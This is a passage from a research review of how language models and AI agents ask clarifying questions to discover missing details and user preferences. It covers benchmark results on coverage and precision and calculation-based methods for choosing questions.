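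Different instructions told the models to ask only when they could not otherwise solve the task and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. This eliminated most questions about tasks with no missing information, but also many useful ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano never asked about the missing scoring rule and instead assumed one without mentioning that it was missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 97 percent of its runs.

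Under these stricter instructions, failing to ask was a larger problem than asking about the wrong topic. No model asked about the wrong topic in more than 8 percent of incomplete tasks, partly because the models rarely asked anything. Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in 16 percent of the tasks with no scoring rule, and half of those questions were about something other than the missing rule.

Asking usually helped. The models predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 percent of the column tasks when they couldn't ask, and in 2 to 24 percent when they could ask one question. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these rates may no longer apply. The same instructions produced different results on the two kinds of task. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94 percent of the incomplete column tasks and in none of the complete ones, but it asked in only 70 percent of the tasks where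 the scoring rule was missing.

One likely explanation is that some gaps are easier to see. A table with two possible target columns makes it fairly obvious that something is missing and what to ask. A missing scoring rule is easier to overlook because a model can fill in a familiar one. Stoisser and colleagues examined the models' work in runs where the models could not ask questions. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the problem in 64 percent of the column tasks, but no model ever noted a missing scoring rule. Models that noticed a problem did not necessarily tell the user, and at most 4 percent of any model's final answers presented the choice as an assumption that the user could correct.

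The gaps in Ask2Decide are even harder to see, because the records give a definite time of 11:40 with no sign that it is out of date. Similarly, nothing in a request for a restaurant on Friday evening shows that the user's noise preference is missing.

Even a model that knows something is missing may choose the wrong question. Each problem in *QuestBench*, a reasoning benchmark, lacks one fact, and the model must pick, from several options, the question that would supply it. The models tested did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning. They often picked the wrong question even for problems they could solve when nothing was missing. The results date from 2025, so current models may do better.

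### What models consider worth knowing

A chatbot often has to explore someone's preferences before there is a definite set of options. In that case, no solver can determine which facts matter. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, studied what models favour in this situation. They gave 11 downloadable models short arguments on controversial subjects, such as school uniforms and compulsory voting. They then measured the probability that a model would answer "Yes" when asked whether each argument provided valuable information about a person's views on a given subject.

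The models agreed only loosely. Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.2 and 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. When the subject was multi-party systems, all 11 models gave a high score to an argument about them. When the subject was collectivism, three models scored the same argument at 0.97 or above, and the three Qwen models scored it at zero.

De Lima and Yang then simulated interviews of 100 steps. At each step, the program offered seven views to ask about, usually four on the current subject and three on others, and pursued the one that the model scored highest. The number of subjects covered ranged from about 23 with one model to 45 with another, compared with 33 when the program chose at random. Replacing the model behind a chatbot could therefore change which preferences it asks about, even if its instructions stay the same. The results don't establish which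 model chose best, because the interviews did not lead to a decision. The models also only scored the options and did not write any questions.

When the instructions included the person's earlier answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave an average score of 0.89 to views very similar to ones the person had already confirmed. The average fell to 0.26 when the instructions also said that repeated information was less valuable. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored similar views above 0.95 in both cases. A developer who wants a chatbot to move on to new subjects may therefore have to tell it to, and check that it complies.

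## Which preferences and choices go unasked?

A model that asks about new subjects can still miss the one that determines the answer. Hu and colleagues studied such omissions in database queries. They used a benchmark's reference programs to identify the choices that a correct answer depends on, most of which are technical.

### Tracing a wrong result to a missing question

Hu and colleagues split the work into three phases. In the first, the model reads the request, a description of the tables and some background notes, then lists the choices it considers open. For each one, it states its default assumption, the alternatives and why the request does not settle the choice, then asks a question. In the second phase, another language model consults the reference program and answers in plain words, without showing code. Questions about the data are answered directly from the data. In the third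 phase, the model writes its program using the request, its questions and the answers. If the result is still wrong, the record shows in which phase the deciding choice was mishandled.

One request asked which school in Contra Costa had the most test takers. The model asked which column to use for the county, what to do about ties, which school name to display and how to treat missing counts. It received a good answer to each question, but its program returned an empty value instead of Dougherty Valley High, because the table also contained summary rows with no school name and the model had not asked whether to leave them out. This is hardly a matter of preference, since anyone asking for a school would want those rows excluded, and the model could have discovered the problem by looking at the data. Other unasked questions do depend on what the user means, such as whether they want the number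 of withdrawals or their total value.

Twelve models attempted the benchmark's 1,534 requests, and all did better after asking questions than when they wrote a program straight away. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best, rose from 72 to 82 percent correct, and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 38 to 66 percent. After asking questions, Qwen3.6-27B corrected 351 of its mistakes but also got 76 requests wrong that it had previously got right.

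Hu and colleagues examined the remaining failures of four models:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | Failures due to an unasked choice | Failures due to a poor answer | Failures in using the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 82% | 82% | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84% | 77% | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 71% | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 67% | 72% | 14% | 14% |

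For every model, unasked choices caused more failures than poor answers did, and for three of the four they caused most of the failures. The models' questions were mostly relevant, so a user reading them would have had little reason for concern. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest precision and the lowest coverage. It usually asked one or two questions, while the other models more often asked at least three.

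Precision and coverage here describe only the requests that a model still got wrong, and coverage was probably better on the rest. Each model also failed on a different set of requests, so the rows are hard to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest failures, so the requests it failed on may have been the hardest.

The counting method also raises the first phase's share of failures, because it counts each failure only once, at the earliest point where a deciding choice was lost. If a program had both a missing question and a coding error, the failure was attributed to the missing question. A language model assigned the labels. Two people who checked 120 of the failures attributed 57 percent to an unasked choice, compared with the model's 60 percent.

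The form of the questions may explain why relevant questions can still leave gaps. Between 69 and 78 percent were about whether a particular rule applied, which Hu and colleagues interpret as checking an assumption the model had already made. Such a question can correct an assumption only if the model has identified it as one.

### Where the request gives no clue

The models asked about 82 percent of the choices that the wording of the request hinted at, but 43 percent of those with no clue in the request, the table descriptions or the background notes.

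Hu and colleagues also graded how clearly the material stated each choice. The models asked about 52.5 percent of the choices with no clue and 79.5 percent of the others. Choices with no clue were a small minority, so these rates imply that about seven in ten of the omitted choices came with at least a hint. A missing clue makes an omission much more likely, but a partial hint is often not enough to prompt a question either.

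Some of those omissions may have been reasonable. A model that correctly infers a choice from a clue doesn't need to ask about it, but the choice still counts as missed in the coverage figure. The figures for choices with no clue are therefore better evidence that the model should have asked.

The pattern is more extreme in interviews about new websites. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) started with 101 detailed descriptions of websites. Three doctoral students wrote a short version of each that kept only the site's main functions, and listed the missing requirements. These 632 requirements fall into three groups of similar size: how visitors interact with the site, what content it shows, and its visual style. One language model plays the client, and another interviews it, asking one question at a time for up to 20 turns.

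The table shows the share of the missing requirements that each model discovered:

| Model | All | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
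| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

Jin and colleagues see the last column as a weakness in discovering subjective preferences. Another possible explanation is how they wrote the short descriptions. A description might say that visitors can search the site but not what they can search by, and the word "search" gives the interviewer something to ask about. If a description covers only functions, nothing in it prompts a question about colours or layout. The models may have neglected style because it is a matter of taste, because the description didn't mention it, or both.

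Rates near zero for every model could also indicate a problem with the scoring. A language model decided whether each question addressed a missing requirement. Its decisions agreed fairly well with experts' decisions, but that comparison used interviews about a hair salon and a ski resort, not these websites. The rates may also be out of date, since newer models have replaced all seven.

A model can also detect a missing detail and decide not to ask about it, which *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from failing to detect it. The benchmark gives an AI agent control of a simulated iPhone and a record of 3,051 of the owner's past actions. The owner's requests leave out details. The agent can infer some of them from the record, such as the name of a usual restaurant, but can learn others only by asking, such as how many people are coming to dinner tomorrow. Most of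 the details it has to ask for are facts about the occasion, and the owner's lasting tastes are usually in the record.

Ning and colleagues read the failed attempts of two agents, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. In some cases, the agent never treated the missing detail as a choice. For example, one agent had to book a round trip but the user had given no dates, so it accepted the dates already filled in by the app. In others, the agent recognized that a detail was missing but guessed. Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning often mentioned asking the user before settling on a guess.

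The date already in the form hides the need for a question, as an out-of-date deadline does in Ask2Decide, because both are definite values. A visible obstacle prompts more questions. Agents asked 2.3 times as many as usual when the option the user normally preferred was unavailable.

Vague wording can also hide the fact that information is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made office tasks incomplete by either deleting details or replacing them with vague phrases, such as "a specific shade of blue" for a colour code. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 30 percent of the tasks with deletions, but on only 19 percent of those with vague phrases. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages a confident guess, while a deletion may make it obvious that something is missing. The test measured task success rather than questions, so it is indirect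 evidence about what an agent would ask.

### A checklist of things to ask about

If models overlook choices that the request does not bring up, a list of common choices might help. Hu and colleagues built one by comparing programs from three models with the reference programs. They found 2,730 differences and sorted the underlying choices into five kinds:

- which table, column or value the request refers to
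- which records count and how to define terms such as "active"
- how to combine, count or calculate the figures
- what the result should look like, including the number of rows and the treatment of ties
- what to do about missing values, empty results and other edge cases

Edge cases were the hardest to predict. For 81 percent of the differences involving them, nothing in the material indicated how the reference program handled the case.

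The researchers then tested the checklist on three models. The figures are the percentage of requests that each model answered correctly:

| Model | No questions | Questions without the checklist | Questions with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 65% | 75% |

Allowing free-form questions raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points, and adding the checklist raised it by another 10 to 18. The model wrote its own questions in both cases, so the larger improvement came from telling it what to ask about.

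However, the checklist had an advantage on this test because it came from mistakes on the same benchmark, including some made by DeepSeek V4 Pro. The list did not include mistakes from the other two models, so the benefit carries over to other models, but the experiment does not show whether it carries over to other kinds of task.

The checklist may also have helped by producing more questions, since each extra question brings another answer based on the reference program. Hu and colleagues compared only accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from more questions and how much from better-chosen ones.

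A checklist, like a conjoint analyst's list of attributes, helps only with the items on it. But even a very short one might help in the website interviews, where the single entry "visual style" would cover about a third of the missing requirements. Jin and colleagues propose giving interviewers a structured map of requirements to work through, but have not tested it.

Models don't always cover everything on a checklist they are given. Hu and colleagues examined failures by models that had the checklist and found that these models left out 18 to 33 percent of the choices in the requests they got wrong.

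### How users want things explained

Two people who ask the same medical question may need the same facts but different explanations. One may want plain language and reassurance, and the other precise terms. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models discover such preferences. A different team developed GATE.

The study used language models to create 100 fictional users, each with a personality, a background and some areas of expertise. A user might care about any of 20 to 25 attributes, including technical vocabulary, analogies and emotional support, but only some of them matter for a given problem. For example, the same person may want technical terms when studying for a medical exam and plain words in an emergency. The model being tested is given none of this information, but it can talk with a simulated user for up to five turns before answering a problem in mathematics,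 science, medicine or everyday reasoning.

A language model then grades how well the answer suits the user on each relevant attribute, with 5 as the best grade. The overall score is

alignment = Σ wⱼ gⱼ

where gⱼ is the grade for attribute j and wⱼ is how much that attribute matters to the user. The weights add up to 1. Suppose plain language has a weight of 0.7 and reassurance 0.3. An answer graded 4 for plain language and 2 for reassurance scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.

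Models differ in how well their ordinary answers happen to suit people and in how well they can follow preferences they know about. To allow for this, each model also answers once without asking anything and once with the user's full profile. The normalised score is

100 × (score after asking − score without asking) ÷ (score with the full profile − score without asking)

If the generic answer scores 3.0 and the answer with the full profile scores 4.0, rescaling sets these to 0 and 100. A score of 3.2 after asking then becomes 20. A score of 2.9 becomes −10, so the user would have been better off if the model had asked nothing.

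Li, Bose and colleagues tested 21 models on ten sets of problems. The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, or 29 percent. The highest score was 40, so no model closed half of the gap on any set. Claude Opus 4 and four other models had positive scores on all ten.

Asking questions can make an answer worse, and Li, Bose and colleagues suggest this happens because models change things that were already fine. For example, a model might learn that a patient wants simple words and shorten its answer so much that it drops the reassurance in the generic version. If the model never asked about reassurance, it would have no reason to keep it. Incomplete coverage would do harm here, because knowing one preference led the model to neglect another.

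The 29 percent figure is uncertain because 16 of the 61 negative scores are within five points of zero, and chance may explain some of them. Dividing by the gap between the generic answer and the full-profile answer also makes small differences look large when the gap is narrow.

A more basic problem is deciding which preferences matter. Language models chose the relevant attributes for each user, and the researchers checked these choices in 20 scenarios against the judgment of three people. Half of the attributes checked were labeled relevant and half irrelevant. The labels matched the majority view in 61.5 percent of cases, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model could therefore lose points for ignoring something most people would consider irrelevant. The scores also rate the final answer, so they do not show which attributes the model failed to ask about.

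All 21 models predate 2026. Current models may be better at discovering these preferences, though Ning and colleagues' more recent results on phone tasks still show many omissions.

### Would more questions have been enough?

In PrefDisco, the models asked an average of 1.48 questions (1.42 in the paper's introduction) out of a possible five. Conversations with more questions tended to lead to better-suited answers, with a correlation of 0.445. But when Li, Bose and colleagues made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, the effect depended on the subject. More questions improved alignment on social and everyday reasoning problems but reduced it on mathematics and science.

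The strongest evidence that models ask too little comes from Ning and colleagues, who tested the most recent models. Their 130 tasks averaged 0.89 details that the agent could learn only from the user, but agents sent between 0.08 and 0.35 messages per task. Claude Opus 5 asked about 44 percent of these details, and the other six agents asked about 11 to 26 percent. Between 60 and 77 percent of what the agents asked for was necessary and new.

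Ning and colleagues then told two agents to study the request and the owner's record before starting, identify whatever they could not infer, and ask about it:

| Agent | Coverage | Precision | Messages per task | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, usual instructions | 26% | 60% | 0.24 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | 85% | 43% | 1.37 | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, usual instructions | 21% | 71% | 0.21 | 26% |
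| Qwen3.8-27B, asking first | 69% | 61% | 0.84 | 35% |

Claude Sonnet 5 could evidently identify most of the missing details when instructed to look for them, so its low coverage under the usual instructions did not come mainly from an inability to think of the right questions. With those instructions to look for missing details, however, more than half of what it asked for was unnecessary.

This may be an easier case than asking about tastes. A restaurant booking app has fields for the date, time and number of people, which every booking needs, but none for how much noise the diner can stand. The benchmark also describes only one fictional owner, so the agents did not have to handle differences in people's habits and wishes.

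More questions also helped in the tests by Pu and colleagues. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was very busy or that the user was waiting to answer. In 300 attempts, the model asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting, compared with 124 when told the user was busy. Being able to ask questions raised the average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the busy one.

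But some models ask many questions and still discover few requirements. GPT-5.2 averaged 20 turns in the website interviews, the maximum, and discovered 13 percent of the requirements. DeepSeek V3.2 discovered 32 percent in about 11 turns. Each website had only about six missing requirements, so GPT-5.2 had enough turns to ask about all of them. However, the turn counts are doubtful, because 20 turns in each of 101 interviews would make about 2,000 questions, and the paper's breakdown by type of question lists 437 for GPT-5.2.

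DeepSeek V3.2 did worse when Jin and colleagues had it reason in writing before each question. It stopped after about six turns and discovered 19 percent of the requirements. A larger share of its questions were useful, but it asked too few to compensate. Stopping early was a cause of this model's low coverage, but even with more turns it almost never discovered requirements about style.

### Clients who volunteer nothing

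The simulated users in most of these studies answer only what the model asks. This lets researchers credit the model for what it discovers, but it could make omissions look more harmful than they would be with talkative people. Someone ordering a website might mention their favourite colour without being asked.

Jin and colleagues checked their simulated client against 33 interviews with people playing the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. At each turn, they replaced the person's reply with a simulated one. The simulated client failed to reveal a requirement in 13 percent of the cases where the person had revealed one, and revealed one in 8 percent of the cases where the person had not. This suggests that the simulated client is only slightly too reserved.

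The interviews by Korn and colleagues suggest a larger difference. In them, GPT-4o, which is older than all seven models in the website study, brought out 61 percent of the requirements in full, compared with 32 percent for the best model in the website interviews. The two studies used different requirements and scoring, so the gap may have little to do with the client. Still, people could mention things the interviewer had not asked about, while the software client was told not to.

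*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of travel-planning tasks, uses a simulated user that volunteers a preference when the conversation goes several turns without progress. The user also speaks indirectly. Instead of asking for a direct flight, it might say that it keeps a tight schedule and likes to spend little time in transit.

Even with this help, at most 34 percent of the preferences were revealed in the main test. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, obtained 26 percent by asking, and the user volunteered another 8 percent. The smallest Qwen model obtained more from what the user volunteered than from its own questions. These are 2025 models, but the result suggests that coverage is not low only because users don't volunteer their preferences. Allowing more turns did not reliably improve the models' recommendations, and longer conversations often became repetitive or went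 off topic.

Simulated users are more helpful than people in one respect, because they have a complete list of their preferences and can answer any question about it, while people overlook some of their own.

### Answers that models misuse

A model can also ask the right question and then waste the answer. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for seven kinds of fault in attempts where an agent had asked the user something. An attempt could have several faults. The ranges cover five models:

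| Fault | All attempts with questions | Failed attempts with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly formed questions | 45–97% | 50–98% |
| Questions about the wrong things | 35–47% | 53–68% |
| Too few questions | 21–31% | 36–54% |
| Too many questions | 8–38% | 15–46% |
| Misunderstanding the reply | 8–30% | 13–37% |
| Not using the answer properly | 7–15% | 6–41% |
| Asking at the wrong time | 0–4% | 0–6% |

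The first fault is the most common but probably not the most serious, because it usually means the agent put several questions in one message. Asking about the wrong things includes both omissions, such as failing to ask about a critical detail, and unnecessary questions, such as asking for something the agent could have found itself. It was more common than misuse of the answer for every model, both in failed attempts and overall. Misuse still occurred in 41 percent of the failed attempts by Gemini 3 Flash and 35 percent of those by Gemini 3 Pro.

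UserBench shows that a model can score higher on its recommendations while learning less about its users. Claude 4 Sonnet learned the most about its users, but GPT-4o made slightly better recommendations. GPT-4o could also succeed by offering more guesses. When models could suggest several options in each category and were scored on the best one, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1, even though the share of preferences revealed in its conversations fell from 27 to 15 percent.

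Tailoring answers to a user's preferences can also make them less accurate. In PrefDisco, models solved 65.2 percent of problems correctly when they gave generic answers, 61.8 percent when they received the user's full profile, and 60.1 percent when they had to ask about preferences. About two-thirds of the loss therefore occurred without any conversation. The loss was largest in competition mathematics, where a user's wish for a simpler explanation may rule out the method the model would normally use.

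Among the database models, better coverage did not always lead to better results. In the requests each model got wrong, Qwen3-Max asked about the largest share of choices. It failed 156 times because it had not asked about a choice, compared with 203 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it failed 404 times in all, compared with 281 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of Qwen3-Max's failures came after it had asked the right question, because the answer was inadequate or because the model did not use it or turned it into the wrong code.

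## Can a calculation choose better questions?

When instructed to look for gaps, Claude Sonnet 5 asked about most of the missing details in the phone tasks. This suggests that models can often write the questions they omit. Several research teams have split the work between a language model, which proposes questions or attributes, and a separate calculation, which picks what to ask. OPEN used this approach to select comparisons between news topics, and the Battleship program used it to pick from up to ten questions.

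The calculation starts with a set of possible user preferences and a prediction of how the user would answer each question under each one. A question is useful only if the predicted answers differ, because the user's answer will then rule out some of these preferences. Either the researchers or the language model can supply the set, and this choice affects which omissions a method can repair.

### Picking one of ten products

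*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) gives an example of the problem. A customer wants one of six phone cases. Five are plastic and five fit an iPhone, while two are green, two red, one blue and one purple. GPT-4 first asked whether the case was plastic and then whether it was for an iPhone. Both answers were yes, and each ruled out only one case. GPT-4 needed five questions, although three are always enough. If all six cases are equally likely, the question about plastic provides 0.65 bits of information on average, and "Is it green?" provides 0.92.

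Their method works as follows at each turn:

1. GPT-4 writes eight yes/no questions.
2. For each product, GPT-4 answers every question as a customer who wants that product.
3. A program calculates how much entropy each question would leave on average, and asks the one that would leave the least.
4. The program drops the products that don't fit the customer's answer.

If ten products remain, a question with seven predicted yeses and three noes would leave 2.44 bits of uncertainty on average. A question with five of each would leave 2.32, so the program asks that one.

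The researchers tested this on 150 shopping tasks, each with ten products of one type, such as HDMI cables. GPT-4 also played the customer, who wanted one of the ten. After three questions, the method found the right product more often than GPT-4 alone did after four, even when GPT-4 reasoned in writing before each question. The method had no clear advantage after one question.

The test favoured the calculation because GPT-4 both predicted the answers and played the customer, following the same instructions each time. Its predictions therefore matched the customer's answers almost perfectly, whereas a human customer might disagree with GPT-4 about which phone cases count as heavy. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the size of the improvement is now mainly of historical interest.

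### Possibilities that the model imagines

Most requests don't come with a list of ten options. Kobalczyk and colleagues had the language model write the possibilities as well as the questions. In their ten-turn version of Twenty Questions, the model had to identify an animal. At each turn, it named 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and wrote five yes/no questions. It then predicted the answer to each question for each animal, and a program scored each question by the entropy of those answers. A question that splits the animals ten to ten scores 1 bit, one that splits them 18 to two scores 0.47, and one with the same answer for all 20 scores zero.

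As the answers accumulated, the models increasingly named animals that contradicted them, so the researchers had the model check its list and replace the ones that didn't fit. After ten questions, the model ranked ten guesses. It scored 10 if the right animal came first and zero if the animal was missing. The averages cover 15 animals, with five runs for each:

| How the system chose each question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B |
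|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote one question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| The model wrote five and picked one itself | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| The program picked the most even split | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| The program weighted animals by the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

The most even split did best with all three models, but GPT-4o mini did almost as well when it picked from its own five questions. The program's advantage there was mainly speed, with scores of 4.4 and 3.8 after five questions. The last row supports treating all the animals as equally likely, because using the models' own probabilities led to worse choices of question.

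In a second test, the model had to write a computer program from an ambiguous description. One task was to remove from a list all numbers that occur more than once. Given 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 4, 3, 5, or it could return only 3. The system can ask the user which result is right. It can run every candidate program, so it doesn't have to guess their outputs.

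After four questions that asked the user to confirm or reject a proposed result, these were the shares of correct programs:

| Problems and model | Ordinary questions | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71% | 86% |
| Easier problems, GPT-4o mini | 80% | 82% |
| Harder problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 71% |
| Harder problems, GPT-4o mini | 63% | 75% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues concluded that selection helps more capable models less, but for these two models that was true only on the easier problems. On the harder ones, GPT-4o mini gained more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. A stronger model may need less help only when the task leaves it little room to improve. The questions concern technical choices. Some of the overall improvement after four questions may have come from the worked examples in the answers, which can help a model write better code even when the description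 is clear.

### Asking only when it is worth it

These methods pick the most informative question but don't calculate whether to ask one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare the value of asking with the value of acting immediately. In their test on ambiguous factual questions, the language model rates how well each of its five guesses at the user's meaning fits the conversation. The system rescales these ratings to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities. The model also writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates how a user with each meaning in mind would reply, revises its guesses, drafts an answer and scores it. The system subtracts a penalty for long messages and asks the best question only if its expected score is higher than that of answering immediately.

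The researchers compared this with a version that tried to reduce uncertainty about the user. With GPT-5.4 mini, the two gave answers of similar quality, but the version that reduced uncertainty asked more questions. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison is less flattering to both calculations:

| Method | Questions | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ordinary prompting | 3.8 | 0.541 |
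| Value of information, medium budget | 4.0 | 0.544 |
| Value of information, best result | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, best result | 5.3 | 0.540 |

With about four questions, the value-of-information calculation did only slightly better than ordinary prompting. Its best result was 0.012 higher than ordinary prompting's but required almost two more questions per conversation. The calculation was more clearly useful for deciding when to stop. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, the system asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, while the other methods asked more. Longer reasoning did not replace the calculation, because GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above low.

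The test in the simulated kitchen, which used Llama 3.1 70B, comes closer to testing personal preferences. The new system satisfied 56 percent of the hidden preferences of users it had not seen. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than the new system.

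But the 56 percent came from a version that was given the full preferences of other users. Without those examples, the system satisfied 49.5 percent of preferences, about the same as the assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. The calculation saved users a lot of effort, but much of the gain in satisfied preferences came from the examples, which can improve the model's guesses before any calculation begins.

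The system looks only one question ahead. *BED-LLM* (2025), which describes a related method based on information gain, notes that this can lead to worse choices later in a conversation. For example, such a system would ask neither of the two colleagues who might share a car.

### Learning which preferences go together

A system can also learn about a preference without asking about it. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that learns which preferences go together from the complete preference profiles of earlier users. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.

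For each attribute, CAPE learns a formula that predicts a user's preferred value from their preferences on the other attributes. It starts each new conversation with the average user's preferences as its predictions. It then asks about the attribute whose answer is expected to be most informative, or the one whose prediction is most uncertain, and uses the answer to update its predictions for all the others. After five questions, it passes a complete predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

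The researchers used simulated users and four sets of problems from PrefDisco. Each problem comes with 15 listed attributes, such as humour or formal definitions, and a user cares about only two to four of them on average. If a user cares about three, five questions picked at random will cover one of the three on average.

CAPE adapts its questions to each user's answers. In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving, and CAPE asks both whether they want a conversational tone. It next asks the user who strongly wants one about humour, and the user who strongly doesn't about formal definitions. It discovers all three of each user's preferences.

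The main comparison was with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Here the model, Llama 3.1 8B, earned a reward when the final answer suited the user. As in PrefDisco, 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one based on the full profile:

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Everyday reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with instructions only | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
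| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE beat reinforcement learning by 12.3 points on average, but much of this advantage required no questions. An assistant that assumed the average user's preferences beat the trained model on three of the four sets, and CAPE's five questions added 5.3 points to that assistant's score. The table also doesn't show how CAPE would compare with a leading model, because Llama 3.1 8B is small.

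When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE changed its next question 39 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 28 percent for the model trained with reinforcement learning, which asked every user the same questions on the mathematics problems. But changing the question is not enough. CollabLLM, which other researchers trained to be more interactive, changed its next question 28 to 44 percent of the time but scored only 20 to 26, because it moved between general subjects such as the user's background.

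Bose and colleagues then tested the two parts of CAPE separately. Without the learned connections between preferences, scores stayed close to the average-user result, however many questions the system asked. When they kept the connections but chose questions at random, the answers' grades fell by only about 0.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, no more than the variation between repeated runs. By another measure, five selected questions did as well as six random ones. The benefit therefore came mostly from what CAPE inferred after each reply, and the choice of question added little.

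The result therefore depends heavily on how predictable people are. Language models wrote the profiles, and their fictional users may be more consistent than real ones. The researchers also removed attributes that fewer than three users cared about, because there was too little data to learn from. This kind of inference is most likely to fail people with unusual combinations of preferences, as in Park and colleagues' two-group model. Someone who dislikes both a chatty tone and formal definitions would get the formal definitions unless CAPE asked about them.

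### When the model decides what is irrelevant

A language model can also narrow the search by marking attributes that don't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, did this for a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how a person wants it to carry things. A person showing the arm how to carry a mug may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot can learn what the demonstration leaves out by showing the person two movements and asking which one they prefer.

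In each of two simulated scenes, the robot has a list of eight attributes. Four matter, such as the distance to the laptop, and four are distractors, such as the distance to an apple. A statistical check identifies attributes that the robot learned poorly from the demonstrations. GPT-5.2 judges ten times whether each attribute is relevant, and the majority answer is used.

The robot then revises its estimates of how much the attributes matter. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught attributes and resets those for the poorly taught ones. For the irrelevant ones, it sets the weight close to zero, with more confidence if more of GPT-5.2's ten votes agree. The program still picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, but most of the remaining uncertainty now concerns the poorly taught attributes, so most comparisons are about those.

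In simulation, the robot's movements scored 13.0 percent higher than with the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3 percent higher after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8 percent, after four comparisons in one version of a task. When the researchers only marked irrelevant attributes, the robot improved less than with the full method. Much of the gain came from discarding misleading conclusions about attributes the robot had learned poorly from the demonstrations.

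The method also worked in a study with 12 people, and telling participants which attribute the robot was unsure about added a further improvement of about the same size. The researchers supplied the correct labels, so the study did not test GPT-5.2's judgment. They also told participants what the robot should achieve, such as staying close to the table, so the answers reflect those goals and not necessarily the participants' own preferences.

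A wrong label can do different kinds of damage. If the robot treats a well-taught attribute as poorly taught, it throws away something it had learned. In the simulations, its movements were worse at first, then improved as comparisons replaced the lost information.

Labelling a relevant attribute as irrelevant is harder to correct, although Merker and colleagues did not measure this error separately. The robot becomes confident that the attribute has no weight, so it judges a comparison that would show otherwise to be uninformative. Enough answers could still change its estimate. But when the robot tells people to focus on the poorly taught attributes, their answers cannot correct a wrong "irrelevant" label, because the robot assumes that they reflect nothing else. The researchers acknowledge that labelling errors carry over into the robot's estimates, and leave it to future work to update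 the labels as answers arrive.

GPT-5.2's instructions also make this kind of error more likely. The model must judge what a typical person would consider necessary, and mark an attribute irrelevant if its importance is unclear. This keeps the number of comparisons low but disadvantages people with unusual wishes. Likewise, a chatbot that judged that only 1 percent of diners want a lively restaurant would ask nearly any other question before one about noise.

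### A question that scores zero

The chatbot in that example could at least ask about noise eventually. The calculation doesn't help if the model never considers that diners might differ on noise.

Suppose a chatbot imagines 20 people looking for a restaurant. Ten want vegetarian food, ten want meat, and all 20 want somewhere quiet. A question about diet scores 1 bit because it splits them in half, while a question about noise scores zero because they would all be predicted to give the same answer. Even if the model has written an excellent question about noise, the program won't choose it. Once the user answers the question about diet, a single restaurant suits every remaining imagined diner, so the system calculates that its choice is certain to be right, but if half of real diners want a lively place, it will be wrong half the time.

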